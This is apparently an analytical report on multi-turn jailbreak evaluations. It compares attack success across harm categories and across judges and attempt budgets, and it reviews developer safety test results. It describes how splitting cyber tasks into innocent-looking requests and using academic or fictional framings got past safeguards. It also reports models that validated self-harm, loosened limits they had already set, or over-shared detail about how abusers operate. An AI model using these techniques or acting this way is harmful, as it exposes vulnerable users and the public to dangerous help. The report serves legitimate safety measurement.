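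Some of the pattern may come from how it was measured. The plain rate for violent crimes is based on three unsafe replies out of 192 (24 requests to each of eight models). If that rate is low partly by chance, the gap calculated from it is too wide. The requests were also not a random sample of each hazard.

Errors by the judges may have added to the effect. On a sample labelled by people, they flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. They must have made this error less often across the whole benchmark, or the overall rate would have been higher than 18.65%. But Maple and colleagues found that replies to jailbreaks are harder to score than replies to plain requests. If the judges wrongly flagged 10% of safe replies under attack and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones, as they did in the human-labelled sample, an attack with no effect would seem to raise the rate for violent crimes from 1.56% to about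 11%, but the rate for sexual content only from 20.31% to about 25%.

*MultiBreak* found a similar pattern with actual conversations. It compared single-message attacks with six-turn conversations in the five categories where single-message attacks succeeded least often. Success rates were up to 44.8% higher in the conversations, which probably means percentage points. This supports the idea that categories that look safe in single messages can be very vulnerable in conversation. But choosing the five lowest of 26 categories also selects those that scored low by chance, and their rates would tend to rise in any second test. The six-turn conversations also had an advantage because they had already worked on other models.

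The multi-turn gap is a poor guide to which harms need the most attention, because a wide gap can simply mean that a model refuses plain requests well. In the MLCommons results, the gap is 4.1 points for hate and 14.2 for weapons, yet attackers obtained hateful replies more often than unsafe replies about weapons.

### Some differences remain when every plain request fails

If single-message success is close to zero for every harm, the gaps between single-message and multi-turn success should be equal on arithmetic alone, so any difference between harms must come from the conversation. The study by Hagendorff and colleagues comes close to this, since direct requests almost never drew a top-scoring harmful answer. In its ten-turn conversations, top-scoring answers made up 7.89% of the target models' replies for cybercrime but only 2.31% for drugs. The shares for violence, self-harm and general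 illegal activity were also sizeable, while those for poisons and weapons were closer to the share for drugs.

These percentages are shares of replies, so they are much lower than the share of conversations that succeeded. They also depend on what the attacker did after its first success. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail and so got more top-scoring replies, whereas DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped. Each category had only ten requests, so a few unusually easy ones could raise its percentage a lot. Even so, cybercrime requests produced more than three times as many top-scoring replies as drug requests, with the same attackers and targets.

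One possible explanation is that some harmful projects can be split into questions that look harmless individually, even though the combined answers are dangerous. Other requests have wording that makes the intent obvious, because the text itself is the harmful part, as with a threat or a slur. A multi-turn conversation should help an attacker much more with projects that can be split.

Hagendorff and colleagues' results fit this idea only partly. Making drugs or poisons also involves a series of technical steps, yet those categories had low shares. One difference is that far more people have legitimate reasons to ask about subjects related to cybercrime. Several of the ten cybercrime requests concern standard security tools that students and professionals use every day, and a model that refused to discuss them would be useless for security work. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest other causes,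 including how much safety training and filtering developers devote to each subject, and what the training data contains.

### Weapons

In the MLCommons results, the gap between plain requests and attacks is wide for weapons almost entirely because models rarely complied with the plain requests. Under attack, they complied 17.85% of the time, slightly below the average for all hazards. Hagendorff and colleagues found that conversational attacks about weapons and explosives were less successful than average. Judging by the label, Cisco's 3.70% for bomb threats probably measures requests for threatening messages, whose wording shows their intent, rather than requests for help building weapons.

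Biological weapons are a separate case because some developers have added special safeguards against them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measured how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the same work, reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories, a 30-fold difference.

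Davies says the times are a rough measure, and they don't convert into success rates. They are still relevant to conversation because he describes a universal jailbreak as something that lets a user carry out a harmful process over many exchanges with the model. The times also apply to whole systems, including any filters around the model.

The UK AI Security Institute gives two reasons for the difference between categories. Some safeguards, such as an extra model that monitors conversations, may cover only one kind of misuse, and subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend because a strict filter blocks few legitimate users. The time needed to jailbreak a leading model for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two systems released six months apart. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment by companies, and much less to models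 becoming more intelligent.

This helps reconcile the weapons results. Maple and colleagues tested open-weight models, whose users can remove or leave out any outer filter, so weapons had no special protection once a disguised request got past the model's own refusals. In a closed product, a dedicated filter may still protect against biological misuse after the other refusals fail. That protection is incomplete, since the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

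### Cybercrime

The evidence that harmful content becomes easier to obtain over a conversation is most consistent for cybercrime. It had the highest share of top-scoring replies in Hagendorff and colleagues' study. In *MultiBreak*, intrusion and phishing were both in the top five, and the broader cyber group made up 10.0% of the requests but 16.2% of the successful conversations. The two studies used different attackers and judges, and mostly different targets.

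Cyber work also suits a gradual approach, because defenders and intruders often need the same information about a weakness, and the user's purpose may become clear only in the last step, or never. CAISI's exploit-development tasks are an example, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. A test that counts refusals would miss the risk in these tasks.

The effect on the multi-turn gap is harder to estimate. MLCommons has no separate cybercrime category, and its nearest is probably non-violent crimes. The gap there was 11.6 points, 1.8 more than the arithmetic predicts, which is a small difference given 24 requests. Hagendorff and colleagues provide the better estimate, because almost every direct request in their study failed. Special training can also change the result, as two defences against multi-turn attacks reduced success much more for cyber requests than for high-risk advice.

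### Hate speech

Attackers gain less from spreading a request for hate speech over several harmless-looking questions, because the text itself is the harm and the model has to write it at some point. They can still lead up to it gradually or present it as fiction. Under the MLCommons scoring rules, a complete piece of hateful rhetoric that someone could distribute counts as unsafe, even if it contains no instructions.

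Hate speech also starts from a high rate. It had the highest single-turn rate of any content type in Conley and Chang's tests of closed models, at 27.53%, and its plain rate in the MLCommons test was 17.71%, joint second highest of the 11 hazards. Both figures depend on the prompts the researchers chose, and only Cisco's prompts included jailbreak techniques. Arithmetically, starting rates this high should produce a small gap, and the MLCommons gap was small.

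How much easier hate speech becomes to obtain over a conversation is still uncertain, because the best evidence comes from single messages. Hagendorff and colleagues had no hate category, and Cisco's published multi-turn figures don't include one that matches its single-turn label. In *MultiBreak*, harmful speech and misinformation together made up 17.5% of the original requests and 15.9% of the conversations, which suggests they were neither unusually easy nor unusually hard to obtain over several turns. For someone choosing a model to moderate or write public messages, the single-turn rate is probably more useful.

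### Self-harm

In the MLCommons test, attacks affected self-harm less than any other hazard except sexual content. The rate of unsafe replies rose from 14.06% to 16.05%, and the rate under attack was the second lowest of the 11 hazards. The arithmetic gives an expected rise of 4.6 points, so models resisted the attacks slightly better than expected. The difference could easily be chance, since the plain requests drew only 27 unsafe replies out of 192.

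The failure rate for plain requests may be fairly high because the MLCommons rules count a reply as unsafe if it endorses, normalises or excuses the behaviour, even if it gives no instructions. A sympathetic reply to a distressed user could break this rule by agreeing too readily, with no attacker involved, so disguising the request would add little to the rate.

There is little multi-turn evidence on self-harm. *MultiBreak* has only about 280 conversations on self-harm and manipulative AI combined, out of 10,389. Self-harm accounted for a sizeable share of the top-scoring replies in Hagendorff and colleagues' study, which suggests that a persistent attacker can get detailed instructions even though direct requests nearly always fail.

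All of these tests also treat the user as an opponent trying to extract instructions. Someone in distress may not be hiding anything and may not know at the start where the conversation is going. They might begin by talking about sleep or loneliness and mention a plan to harm themselves many messages later. The model has to notice the change in the user's state, but a test that checks only for harmful instructions would record a success even if the model missed every sign. Developers such as Anthropic have built separate conversation tests for this situation.

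## What do developers' own conversation tests show for self-harm, child safety and weapons?

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, gave a harmless reply to 99.30% of single messages about suicide and self-harm that might signal risk. In longer conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the time. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, its consumer chat service, the conversation figure rose to 94%. These results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing and safety.

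In this test, the simulated user can be a person in distress rather than an attacker, and the model can fail by supporting that person badly without giving any dangerous information. The apparent multi-turn gap of about 39 points, which a set of standing instructions almost closes, may therefore not reflect only vulnerability to jailbreaks.

### How Anthropic tests a conversation

For each test case, Anthropic's policy experts specify an invented user's persona, goals and tactics. A Claude model (Opus 4.6 in this round) writes that user's messages. Anthropic then grades the conversation against a rubric for its risk area. The appropriate response rate is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so one bad reply, even near the end, can fail the whole conversation.

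The newest set of conversations covers influence operations, which are organised campaigns that disguise who is speaking. It has 160 conversations, ten for each of 16 scenarios. The simulated user's deceptive purpose becomes clear only gradually, and many of the tasks look ordinary, such as editing copy or classifying posts. Under the rubric, partial help towards a harmful result counts as harmful, even if the model stops before finishing.

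Anthropic warns against comparing scores across risk areas because each area has its own rubric. A model that scores 84% on child safety and 60% on self-harm isn't necessarily safer on child safety, since the self-harm scenarios may be harder or their rubric stricter. The useful comparisons are between models, or between settings, within one area.

Anthropic reports results for Fable 5.1 through the API with no system prompt and on claude.ai with a near-final version of the system prompt. Neither setting includes the real-time monitoring and other safeguards that Anthropic adds to the finished product. The results without a system prompt also apply to Mythos 5.1, because it is the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations with looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity.

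### Self-harm

The table gives the share of harmless replies to single messages and the share of appropriate conversations. The figures in brackets are Anthropic's error margins, in percentage points.

| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
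| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (±14) | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (±14) | not available |

The five models performed similarly on single messages, and all did far worse in conversation. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a conversation gives a model several chances to fail. If each conversation had ten replies, and each reply failed at Fable 5.1's single-message rate of 0.70%, about 7% of conversations would contain a failure, compared with the 40% measured.

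The rest of the drop probably occurs both because a conversation can develop in ways that make a good reply harder to find and because the two tests apply different standards. Anthropic counts a single reply as harmless if it did not facilitate the harm, but a whole conversation has to be appropriate from start to finish. The difference between the two rates therefore combines the effect of extra turns with the effect of a stricter standard.

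The error margins are too wide to rank the models. If they are 95% intervals, they imply about 50 conversations for each Fable or Mythos model and about 100 each for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The counts probably differ because Anthropic pools results with reasoning on and off where users can choose, and Fable 5.1 always reasons. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one model, yet they scored 58% and 54%, which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Even the 15-point difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is within the combined margin of about 17 points. If each scenario supplied ten conversations, as in the influence-operations set, the results are even weaker evidence of how the models would handle new situations.

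The system prompt had a much clearer effect, raising the rate by 34 points for Fable 5.1, 42 for Fable 5, 27 for Sonnet 5 and 21 for Opus 5. The prompt mattered far more than the choice of model, since the four models were within 11 points of one another without it and within 10 points with it. Fable 5 had the lowest score of the four without the prompt and the highest with it. Unnecessary refusals increased only slightly, with Fable 5.1 refusing 0.45% of harmless questions about self-harm on claude.ai and none through the API.

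The claude.ai figures may somewhat overstate how well the prompt works. Before launch, Anthropic added wording to address weaknesses its reviewers had found in Fable 5.1, including an instruction to avoid describing self-harm as effective, even when the user does so first. A prompt revised to fix failures on a test will tend to do better on that test than in situations nobody anticipated. Users of other companies' products don't get Anthropic's prompt. Anthropic encourages developers who build on the API to add comparable safeguards, but a wellbeing app without them would perform closer to the 60% figure than to the 94%.

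### Self-harm scores from one release to the next

Anthropic's scores for conversations about self-harm do not rise steadily with each release. In the current test, Mythos 5 scored 54%, the later Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 scored 63% and 69%, and Fable 5.1 scored 60%. When it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in how the model responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them.

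Two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly scored 64% and 94% without a system prompt. If the figure for Mythos Preview is right, the fall to 54% for Mythos 5 is much too large to be due to chance. Mythos 5 may be worse at handling these conversations, the test may be harder, or both. Anthropic updates its tests regularly and warns that scores for older models differ from those in their original system cards. For example, it revised its conversations about tracking and surveillance for Sonnet 5 and added a set on election integrity for Opus 5. The five scores in the table are therefore safer to compare with one another than with scores published earlier.

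Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, describes mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5. Then, on 9 November, Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Results have varied so much between releases that Fable 5.1's 60% is a poor basis for predicting Fable 5.2's score.

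### What counts as a failure

The reviewers mainly criticized Fable 5.1 for tending to validate self-harm as a way of coping, by acknowledging that it can relieve or regulate difficult emotions. The model also sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. Anthropic found these statements only in replies that also discouraged self-harm and directed the user towards human support, but still considers them undesirable.

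The model showed similar improvements over Mythos 5. It was less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm. Clinicians dispute the use of these substitutes, and research has not shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. The model was more likely to ask directly whether the user was having suicidal thoughts, and to distinguish those thoughts from urges to self-harm without wanting to die. It also didn't promise that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with the emergency services.

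None of these behaviours is a jailbreak, because the user is not trying to obtain anything the model was trained to refuse. A sympathetic model may agree too readily with what a distressed person says, and a longer conversation gives it more to agree with. The wording Anthropic added to its prompt suggests that this is part of the problem. A similar difficulty appears in single messages, where Fable 5.1's overall harmless rate across 16 policy areas was 94.67%, almost two percentage points below Opus 5's. Most of the difference came from replies about illegal drugs, where the model often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail while trying to reduce harm.

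Anthropic does not break down the 40% of self-harm conversations that failed, so the share involving dangerous information is unknown. The single-message results suggest it is small, though direct requests can understate what a persistent attacker would get. The 39-point gap is best read as an upper limit on the jailbreak gap for these conversations. Claude models also did well against Cisco's attacker, so a model can resist attackers fairly well and still often handle a vulnerable person badly.

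These conversations are also difficult to grade because, as Anthropic explains in a post about protecting users' wellbeing, users' intentions are often ambiguous and the right response is not always clear. For disordered eating, Anthropic publishes single-message scores but no multi-turn rate, and its policy experts read the conversations and describe them. They found that when users described restricting their food, Fable 5.1 still tended to calculate figures such as calorie estimates, mostly to persuade them to eat more. A pass-or-fail grade would not show both the supportive purpose and the risky method.

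### Child safety

Anthropic's child safety tests mainly cover the sexual abuse and exploitation of children, including attempts to normalise practices such as child marriage. The table has the same columns as the one for self-harm.

| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.90% | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 86% (±4) | 99% (±2) |
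| Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 88% (±3) | 96% (±2) |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 88% (±5) | 98% (±2) |
| Mythos 5 | 100% | 89% (±5) | not available |

Fable 5.1 has the lowest conversation score without a system prompt, but its difference from Mythos 5 is within the margin of error. On claude.ai it passed every conversation. The margin of error without a system prompt implies a test of about 150 conversations. If the claude.ai test was the same size, the true failure rate there could still be up to about 2%.

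The child safety failures are closer to jailbreaks than the self-harm failures. Fable 5.1 reliably refused clearly hostile requests and often pointed users to places where they could report abuse or find support. But in some conversations the simulated user presented the subject as academic or protective, and the model accepted this and gave too much detail about how abusers operate. Anthropic argues that someone seeking to harm children would gain little from these answers, because literature written to protect children is equally detailed. That argument is reasonable for this material, but the results also depend heavily on the rubric, which counts as a failure some information that a teacher or social worker might need.

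Anthropic also tested whether the model would help, over several turns, with the technical side of producing or distributing abusive or non-consensual sexual images. A small number of replies gave some assistance, about as many as with Mythos 5. Anthropic's production safeguards, such as its cybersecurity classifiers, made such replies less frequent.

### Biological weapons, extremism and surveillance

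Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 in conversations about biological weapons, violent extremism, and tracking and surveillance, though Anthropic describes the two models' multi-turn results as comparable overall. The drop on biological weapons matters more than most because Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

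Reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. Single-message tests can't detect the second weakness, because it appears only after the model has set a limit earlier in the conversation. Mythos 5.1 also seemed somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise.

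Even where the model engaged further than the reviewers thought ideal, it declined to help with the most dangerous practical steps. In one influence-operations test, it helped with the legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but refused to produce the coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Anthropic didn't find these lapses to be widespread, but it lists the model's ability to sustain a safety judgment through a long conversation as an area for improvement.

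The claude.ai system prompt improved results across the risk areas, and Anthropic says it helped most with biological weapons, self-harm and child safety. Anthropic ran these conversation tests without Fable 5.1's classifiers, which block high-risk biology and cybersecurity requests. The regression therefore shows how the model responds on its own, and a member of the public who tried the same conversation would also have to get past the classifiers.

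Tests by Anthropic's outside testers show how much those outer layers can add, though they concerned cybersecurity. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, had an automated attacker converse with Fable 5.1 to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which both defenders and attackers might ask. The attacker obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

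Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known software exploits, and found no universal jailbreak. In ten sessions, its testers split the work into requests that looked defensive or educational and that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. Because the safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall objective, these results are further evidence that cyber work is unusually easy to divide into innocent-looking parts. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own.

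A newer model can score better in one of these areas and worse in another. Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. A company concerned about one kind of misuse therefore can't assume that a newer model handles it better, even when told that safety has improved in general.

### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which is the problem multi-turn tests try to measure. The acknowledgment covered ordinary use, including by people in distress, as well as deliberate attacks.

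OpenAI published new safety tests in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and that a ChatGPT update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. A relative reduction gives little indication of how often the model still fails, because a 65% cut could take the failure rate from 40% to 14% or from 4% to 1.4%.

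OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports gains of up to 50% on suicide and self-harm, and 16% on harm to others, in tests with one long conversation. In tests that spanned several conversations, the gains were 39% to 52%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model recognising when something a user said earlier changes the meaning of a later request. Like the earlier figures, these gains do not show the final failure rate.

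OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on challenging conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals that the user may intend harm. The model has to piece the signs together and calm the situation, so it could get better at refusing attackers without improving on this test. OpenAI ran the test with and without "safety context", a safeguard outside the model that gathers warning signs from across a user's conversations, and reports significant gains on every set.

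OpenAI's tests for users under 18 and Anthropic's child safety tests measure different things. OpenAI's tests check whether the model applies stricter limits for teenagers in six areas, including eating disorders, self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, by the widest margins on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Anthropic, whose consumer service is for adults only, mainly tests whether a user of any age can get help with harming children.

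At least two developers publish conversation test results for particular kinds of harm. Anthropic gives a rate for each of its main risk areas, usually for several models and both with and without a system prompt. OpenAI covers self-harm and violence in conversation, and reports its multi-turn jailbreak results by the number of attempts an attacker gets. The two sets of scores cannot be used to judge whose models are safer, because Anthropic's conversations come from simulated users with scripted goals, while many of OpenAI's tests draw on difficult cases from real use. OpenAI also built some of its main benchmarks around cases its existing models handled badly, so failure rates on those benchmarks are much higher than a typical user would encounter.

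## How much of the variation comes from the way the tests are run?

Changing only the judge can move a reported success rate by more than 50 percentage points, and giving the attacker ten attempts instead of one can move it almost as far. Many published differences between models and between harm categories are smaller than that. But when one team gave 21 models the same requests, judge and budget, the most and least vulnerable were 66 points apart under one attack and 96 under another. Test conditions can't explain differences that large, but they can easily reorder models with similar rates and create false differences between harm categories.

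### Judges

*MultiBreak* used two automated judges to score the same attacks on five target models. One was Llama Guard, a small Llama model that Meta retrained to recognise unsafe text. The other was GPT-4o-mini, instructed to count an attack as successful only if the reply clearly satisfied the harmful request. The measured success rate against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B was 83.3% with Llama Guard and 26.6% with GPT-4o-mini. The judges' scores also ranked the five models in nearly opposite orders (rank correlation −0.7), with DeepSeek the most vulnerable under Llama Guard and the least vulnerable under GPT-4o-mini.

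The researchers then compared both kinds of judge with human labels on a sample of replies. They published only agreement and error rates, which are consistent with a sample of 149 replies per model and the counts in the last three columns below.

| Target model | Llama Guard, all attacks | GPT-4o-mini, all attacks | Harmful according to people | Of those, Llama Guard found | Of those, the GPT judge found |
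|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 83.3% | 26.6% | 134 of 149 | 109 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 48.0% | 140 of 149 | 114 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 108 of 149 | 98 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% | 104 of 149 | 79 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.8% | 80.4% | 138 of 149 | 107 | 127 |

People judged 90% of the DeepSeek replies harmful, so 83.3% is much closer to the truth than 26.6%. Llama Guard's figure was close partly because its errors cancelled out. It missed 25 harmful replies and wrongly flagged nine of the 15 harmless ones. The GPT judge's accuracy varied widely by target. It caught 92% of the harmful replies from GPT-4.1 mini but only 4% of those from DeepSeek. This unevenness exaggerates the differences between models. The five models' failure rates span 24 percentage points by the human labels but 54 by GPT-4o-mini's.

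The human check may exaggerate how poorly GPT-4o-mini performs as a judge. The GPT judge appears in the results as GPT-4.1-mini, and on the three open-weight models it flagged between 3% and 19% of the sample, far below the rates GPT-4o-mini gave across all attacks. By contrast, Llama Guard's rates on the sample were within about 10 points of its overall rates.

Two newer judges also gave different success rates against DeepSeek: 73.5% with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and 43.9% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. No fixed correction would reconcile the judges, because which one gives the higher rate depends on the attack. On CoSafe, an older set of conversations, the success rate against GPT-5 was 51.9% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.6% with Llama Guard.

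Jiang and colleagues had the same trouble choosing a judge for the Red Queen attack. Three people labelled 100 replies, agreed on every one, and found about two thirds harmful. Of the harmful replies, a keyword search missed 39%, GPT-4o with an existing prompt missed 72%, Llama Guard missed 75%, and a small classifier trained on human ratings missed all of them. A study that relied on the small classifier would have reported a success rate of 0%.

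The target models often added warnings, for instance that a plan was fictional, which misled the judges. With new instructions written for this attack, two judge models each missed only 6% of successful attacks. A judge that works well on one attack can therefore fail on another. Judges can also count too many successes, as in the *AVISE* rerun of Red Queen, where the automated judge counted 60 and people confirmed 16.

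The choice of judge can also create differences between harm categories. On DeepSeek's replies, Qwen3Guard's agreement with the GPT judge was 22% for unlicensed legal or governance advice and 91% for financial theft and economic crime. Agreement here probably means the share of one judge's harmful verdicts that the other confirms. If so, and if the GPT judge flagged 50 of 100 replies in each category, Qwen3Guard would confirm 11 of the legal ones and about 45 of the financial ones. Two categories with the same rate of harmful replies under one judge could therefore differ by 34 points under the other.

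### Attempts

A ten-turn conversation gives an attacker ten chances to succeed, while a single-turn test gives one. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success and a success on any turn counts, the conversation's success rate would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, compared with 5% for the single message, even if the earlier turns had no effect on the target. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only the last reply.

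Extra chances could also contribute to the results of Hagendorff and colleagues, whose targets gave a top-scoring answer to at most 4.3% of direct requests. By the same calculation, a 4.3% chance per reply becomes about 36% over a ten-turn conversation and about 83% over the 40 replies that four attackers could collect. The real contribution must be much smaller, because a model that refuses a plain request once will usually refuse it again.

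In general, applying the formula to an average rate gives an upper limit on the success rate over repeated tries. If half the requests always succeed and half never do, the success rate stays at 50% however many times the attacker tries. In *MultiBreak*, GPT-4o-mini's ASR@1 of 26.6% for DeepSeek would rise to about 95% over ten independent tries if every conversation were equally likely to work. The measured ASR@10 was 77.9%.

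| Target model | ASR@10, Llama Guard | Rise from ASR@1 in points | ASR@10, GPT-4o-mini | Rise from ASR@1 in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 96.8% | 13.5 | 77.9% | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.4% | 14.3 | 86.1% | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 25.6 | 95.7% | 32.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 89.0% | 21.3 | 88.5% | 18.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.4% | 13.6 | 93.2% | 12.8 |

Extra attempts shrink the differences between models. As scored by GPT-4o-mini, the gap between the most and least vulnerable of the five models falls from 54 points after one attempt to 18 after ten. Llama 3.1 8B also moves from third most vulnerable to most vulnerable, so a ranking applies only to the number of attempts used to produce it.

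Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to record a false success. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will record at least one false success on about 40% of requests after ten attempts at each, even if the model never gives a harmful reply.

### Requests

Cisco's multi-turn gaps compare rates on two different lists of requests. Conley and Chang don't say that the two lists ask for the same content, and because they label the lists differently, the published figures give no way to match them. The gap between the two rates is then the sum of two differences:

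published gap = (multi-turn ASR on list B − single-turn ASR on list B) + (single-turn ASR on list B − single-turn ASR on list A)

The study used different lists for its single-turn and multi-turn tests, so the difference between their results combines two effects. One is the effect of a conversation with an attacker who can react. The other is the difference in difficulty between the lists, which is unknown because the study did not send the multi-turn list as single messages.

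For example, the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell from 63.61% on single messages to 28.87% in conversation, a published gap of −34.7 points. If we assume it would have complied with 20% of list B in single messages, the first bracket is +8.9 points and the second is −43.6. On that assumption, conversation made the model less safe, and the gap is negative only because the single-turn list was much harder for it to refuse.

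The positive gaps are uncertain for the same reason, and the true effect could be larger or smaller than published. Conley and Chang also used the recorded verdicts without judging the replies again, so any difference in how the two tests labelled success would add to the gap. They recommend manually reviewing any model whose rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction, which is sensible because a large gap deserves investigation whatever its cause.

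Tests that keep the requests the same tend to find smaller gaps. In a test on 50 new requests, *MultiBreak* also sent each one in its original one-message form.

| Target model | One message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gap for the shorter conversations is between 3 and 13 points, and the longer conversations were not consistently more successful. The one-message rates are rough, since 8% of 50 requests is four successes. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, which also used the same attacks in both formats, found an average gap of about three points, compared with 51 points in Cisco's open-weight study. The matched tests used prewritten messages, while Cisco's attacker could react, so the different lists are only one possible reason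 for Cisco's larger gap.

### Is it the conversation or its content?

People can often condense a successful multi-turn jailbreak into one message without losing much of its effect. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) condensed each of the 537 successful conversations in the MHJ dataset into a single message in three formats, and tested the originals and the condensed versions on four models.

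| Target model | Original conversation | One message, range over three formats | One message, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

In the 12 comparisons with a single format, the condensed version did better than the conversation in six and worse in six. The best-of-three column clearly favors single messages, but it gives them three attempts and the conversation one. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that it shows the best case. Condensing also made the replies somewhat less severe. With GPT-4o mini, the share of replies with the highest possible harm score fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%.

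The study shows that an attacker often no longer needs several turns once an attack exists, but not that the attacker could have found it without them. Every conversation in the dataset had already worked on some model, and its writer could read each reply before choosing the next message. A condensed message includes what the writer learned from those replies.

*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) found the opposite with a different kind of attack. The researchers split harmful requests into smaller questions spread over several turns, then merged the questions into one message as a control. Models still answered some of the merged versions, but GPT-4, acting as judge, rated those answers significantly less harmful than the multi-turn ones. How much condensing a conversation weakens the attack probably depends on whether its messages rely on the model's earlier replies.

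Jiang and colleagues' Red Queen results separate the effect of extra turns from the effect of the story that disguises the request. The table gives the averages across the ten models they tested.

| | One message | Three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Request inside the story | 32.0% | 39.8% |

Extra turns alone added 0.4 points and the story alone added 27.6. Telling the story over three turns instead of one message added another 7.8 points on average, but the effect ranged from a fall of 23 points for Llama3-8B to a rise of 32 for Llama3-70B. Jiang and colleagues conclude that concealment accounts for most of the effect and extra turns add to it. However, they tested extra turns alone only by repeating the request, which rules out an effect of repetition but not of persuasion.

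### Which choices move results most

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, studied why five published multi-turn attacks have different success rates. They divided each attack into five parts: the judge, the overall plan, the writing of messages, the revision of failed messages, and the rules for when to continue, retry or stop. They ran the attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each attack's own judge and its own budget of up to 50 exchanges. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges with no restarts, and counted a success only if three judges all agreed. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

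| Attack | Own budget and judge | Limited budget | Three judges agree | Both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo rose from fourth of the five attacks under the original conditions to first under the controlled ones, while Foot-in-the-Door fell from third to last. Averaged over the five attacks and four target models, stricter judging lowered the success rate by about 32 percentage points and the smaller budget lowered it by about 15. Requiring three judges to agree explains part of the effect of judging, since that rule can only lower a rate. But the drop from judging ranged from about 8 points for Crescendo to 66 for Foot-in-the-Door, so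 the original judges must have differed widely in strictness.

When every attack had the same budget and judge, the results depended most on how the attack writes its messages and moderately on its rules for revising and retrying. The two strongest attacks both write each message after reading the target's last reply, which helps explain why fixed scripts and adaptive attackers can produce such different results for the same model.

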